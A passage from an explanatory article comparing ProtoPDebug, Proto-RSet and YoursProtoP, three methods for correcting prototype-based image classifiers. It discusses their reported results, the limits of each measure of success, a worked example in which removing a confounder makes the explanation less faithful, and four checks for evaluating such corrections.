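|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
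| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Set the weights to zero and retrain the last layer | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |

Proto-RSet was about 45 times as fast as ProtoPDebug and far more predictable. The speed matters to a waiting user, although people spent most of the 33.6 minutes looking at pictures. Retraining the last layer preserved accuracy just as well and took 8.4 minutes, but it only discourages the model from using removed prototypes, and in the tests with random removals these prototypes regained some of their weight.

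These accuracy figures don't measure whether the network stopped relying on the squares. A prototype for an orange square hardly responds to a photograph without one, so removing the prototype should barely affect how the network classifies that photograph. The reliance would show up in images of an albatross with the auklet's orange square beside it, but the study didn't include such images.

Donnelly and colleagues also applied one participant's feedback with both methods and counted the confounded prototypes that remained, meaning those whose box lay mostly on a square. They chose the participant at random from those who had found all 27. Proto-RSet left 7 confounded prototypes (0.5 per cent of its model's prototypes) and ProtoPDebug left 21 (6.3 per cent). These percentages imply that Proto-RSet's model had about 1,400 prototypes and ProtoPDebug's about 330.

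The participant had overlooked the 7 and could still have removed them. ProtoPDebug cannot guarantee this, because its prototypes move during training and can return to a square. However, the comparison covers one person's feedback and apparently one round of correction. ProtoPDebug is designed for several rounds, and a second might have caught many of the 21.

### A skin-cancer prototype that wouldn't go

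Proto-RSet guarantees that accuracy on the training data stays close to the original, but the confounder helps the model classify those same images. If grass predicts a sparrow in the training photographs, a model that still uses the grass through other prototypes will more easily stay within the permitted loss. Donnelly and colleagues recognised part of this problem and allowed the loss to rise by 20 per cent instead of 10 in the user study.

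The guarantee can be hard to interpret. For example, their skin-cancer classifier had 21 prototypes, ten of which either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of the ten raised test accuracy from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. Proto-RSet produced a warning against removing the tenth, and when the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent.

The warning was accurate about performance, but it couldn't show whether the tenth prototype reflected medical evidence or a quirk of the photographs. Donnelly and colleagues then drew 25 new prototypes, nine of which focused mainly on the background. With the new prototypes available, they could remove all 19 unwanted prototypes and keep the original accuracy. Some of the replacements may have supplied better evidence about the lesion, but some may also have carried the same background information even though their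 boxes lie on the lesion.

### Splitting a mixed prototype with YoursProtoP

Some prototypes are on the bird but match several different things. *Personalized Interpretability* introduces YoursProtoP, which lets users split such a prototype in PIP-Net. The user sorts its strongest patches into concept A, concept B and "something else". The method copies the prototype and trains the original to match A and the copy to match B, while the rest of the network stays fixed. It then refits the class weights of both prototypes.

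Users don't have to inspect hundreds of prototypes, because the software picks out the most mixed ones. On the computer-generated FunnyBirds images, the researchers measured the result with

pattern purity = 1/k

where k is the number of different combinations of parts among a prototype's ten strongest patches. If some patches show a red wing with a leg and others show only a leg, k is 2 and the purity is 0.5. After a perfect split, each new prototype scores 1. This was one of the paper's own examples, and it exposes a weakness of the measure: the prototype for "red wing with a leg" still covers two parts but gets a perfect score.

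As the number of splits grew, pattern purity rose, most steeply at first, and accuracy fell. On CUB, automatically splitting ten prototypes raised ordinary purity from 0.84 to 0.90 and left accuracy at 84.3 per cent. The paper compares the 0.90 with other networks' averages, but according to its text the figure covers only the ten split prototypes. It also cites a purity of 0.92 for PIP-Net with the same backbone, so splitting may only have raised those ten to about the purity of the other prototypes.

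Three studies with 18 participants each tested splitting by hand on CUB, Stanford Cars and a dataset of cats and dogs. Each used the ten prototypes that the software considered most mixed:

| Dataset | Judged inconsistent before | Judged more consistent after | Agreement between users | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% | 6 min 9 s |
| Stanford Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% | 9 min 45 s |
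| Cats and dogs | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% | 7 min 58 s |

Participants chose between the old set of patches and the new one, so guessing would give about 50 per cent in the third column. The ratings are well above that, but the screen showed participants which set came from their own sorting. They may have favoured it for that reason, or because it matched the categories they had just invented. Other people might not find the split prototype clearer, especially on cats and dogs, where users often disagreed about the concepts. The researchers suggest that those prototypes contained more than two concepts.

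### What each measure of success can show

The three methods have different aims, so their results can't be used to rank them overall. The evidence for ProtoPDebug is mainly its test performance and activation precision. For Proto-RSet it is mainly speed, accuracy and how well the method carries out the user's requests, and for YoursProtoP it is mainly purity and ratings.

| Measure | Used for | Can show | Cannot show |
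|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on data without the confounder | ProtoPDebug, Proto-RSet | The network can work when the confounder is absent | Whether a misleading confounder would still change the prediction |
| Confounded prototypes left | Proto-RSet against ProtoPDebug | How many boxes still mark the confounder | Whether prototypes with boxes on the bird use it too |
| Constraints met | Proto-RSet | Rejected prototypes have no weight | Whether the user rejected the right ones, or others took over |
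| Activation precision | ProtoPDebug | Heatmaps fall on the bird | Whether the marked pixels produced the score |
| Purity | YoursProtoP | The strongest patches show the same part | Why they match, or what weaker matches show |
| User ratings | ProtoPDebug, YoursProtoP | People accept or prefer the pictures | Whether the pictures describe the calculation |

Accuracy is the only measure in this table that depends on what the network does with the whole image. The other five concern the prototypes or their pictures, and all five can improve while the network still uses the confounder.

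### When the grass disappears only from the explanation

Return to the sparrow in dry grass, and suppose that its species has just two prototypes. One matches the grass. The other's box marks the head, but because of leakage half of its similarity comes from the surrounding grass. The user removes the grass prototype, and the weight of the head prototype doubles to make up for it. With invented numbers, the species' score changes like this:

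| Network and photograph | Grass prototype, similarity × weight | Head prototype, similarity × weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, sparrow in grass | 4 × 1 | 4 × 1 | 8 |
| Before, sparrow in snow | 0 × 1 | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| After, sparrow in grass | 4 × 0 | 4 × 2 | 8 |
| After, sparrow in snow | 0 × 0 | 2 × 2 | 4 |

If a rival species scores 5 in both photographs, the network recognises the sparrow in grass and misses it in snow, both before and after the correction. Yet the correction reduces the number of confounded prototypes from one to zero, satisfies the user's constraint, and raises activation precision from 50 to 100 per cent. Raters would also prefer the new explanation.

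After the correction, the network relies less on the confounder, but its explanation is less faithful. The grass now supplies 4 of the 8 points instead of 6. The original explanation attributed 4 of those 6 points to grass, leaving 2 hidden. The new one attributes all 8 points to the head, so all 4 points from the grass are hidden.

Even without leakage, the network may still rely on the grass. Other prototypes may visibly match it, and a patient user could find and remove them. Information about the grass may also be spread across many prototypes, as with the planted yellow square in Gautam and colleagues' stop-sign network.

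ProtoPDebug's main experiments kept the backbone frozen, which should stop further training from mixing more background into the features of the bird. But the prototypes could still move to positions on the bird where the features already contained background. Proto-RSet and YoursProtoP also leave the backbone unchanged, so none of the three methods removes existing leakage.

### Four checks before and after a correction

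The example suggests testing the network on the same birds, photographed or pasted against different backgrounds, and measuring how far accuracy falls. The images should include backgrounds typical of other species, because a plain background shows only what happens when the confounder is missing. Suppose accuracy falls from 80 to 50 per cent before the correction and from 80 to 65 per cent after it. The correction has then removed about half of the network's dependence on the background, regardless of which prototypes were responsible for it.

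A smaller fall could also result from the extra training, so a control network should go through the same training on the same images, without the feedback. For Proto-RSet, which doesn't retrain the network, a suitable control would be to remove the same number of prototypes at random. For YoursProtoP, it would be to split the same prototypes using shuffled labels.

People who didn't provide the feedback should rate the prototypes from before and after correction, in random order and without knowing which are which. This tests whether other people also find the corrected prototypes more plausible, and avoids the circular scoring of R3, where the same reward model was used to make and score the corrections.

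The last check is to run a faithfulness test on both networks, such as altering everything outside the box. In the sparrow example, replacing the grass around the head would lower the head prototype's similarity from 4 to 2, showing that the similarity depended partly on the grass. Testing both networks shows whether the correction changed the leakage, since some will usually be present from the start.

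| Experiment | Confounder changed in test images | Control without feedback | New raters | Faithfulness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPDebug, planted squares | Removed, not swapped | Yes | No | No |
| ProtoPDebug, natural backgrounds | Swapped to choose the species; unclear for the final scores | No | Yes, though not a blind comparison | No |
| ProtoPDebug, chest X-rays | Partly, through different collections | No | No | No |
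| Proto-RSet, user study | Removed, not swapped | No | No | No |
| YoursProtoP, user studies | No | No | No | No |

YoursProtoP doesn't aim to remove confounders, so the first check matters less for it than the others. The missing result for ProtoPDebug may need little extra work, since Bontempelli and colleagues had already made bird photographs with swapped backgrounds. Reporting accuracy on the ordinary and swapped versions, before and after correction, would show how much correction reduced the dependence on background. Altering the pixels outside each box in the same photographs would show whether the new heatmaps reveal any remaining dependence.
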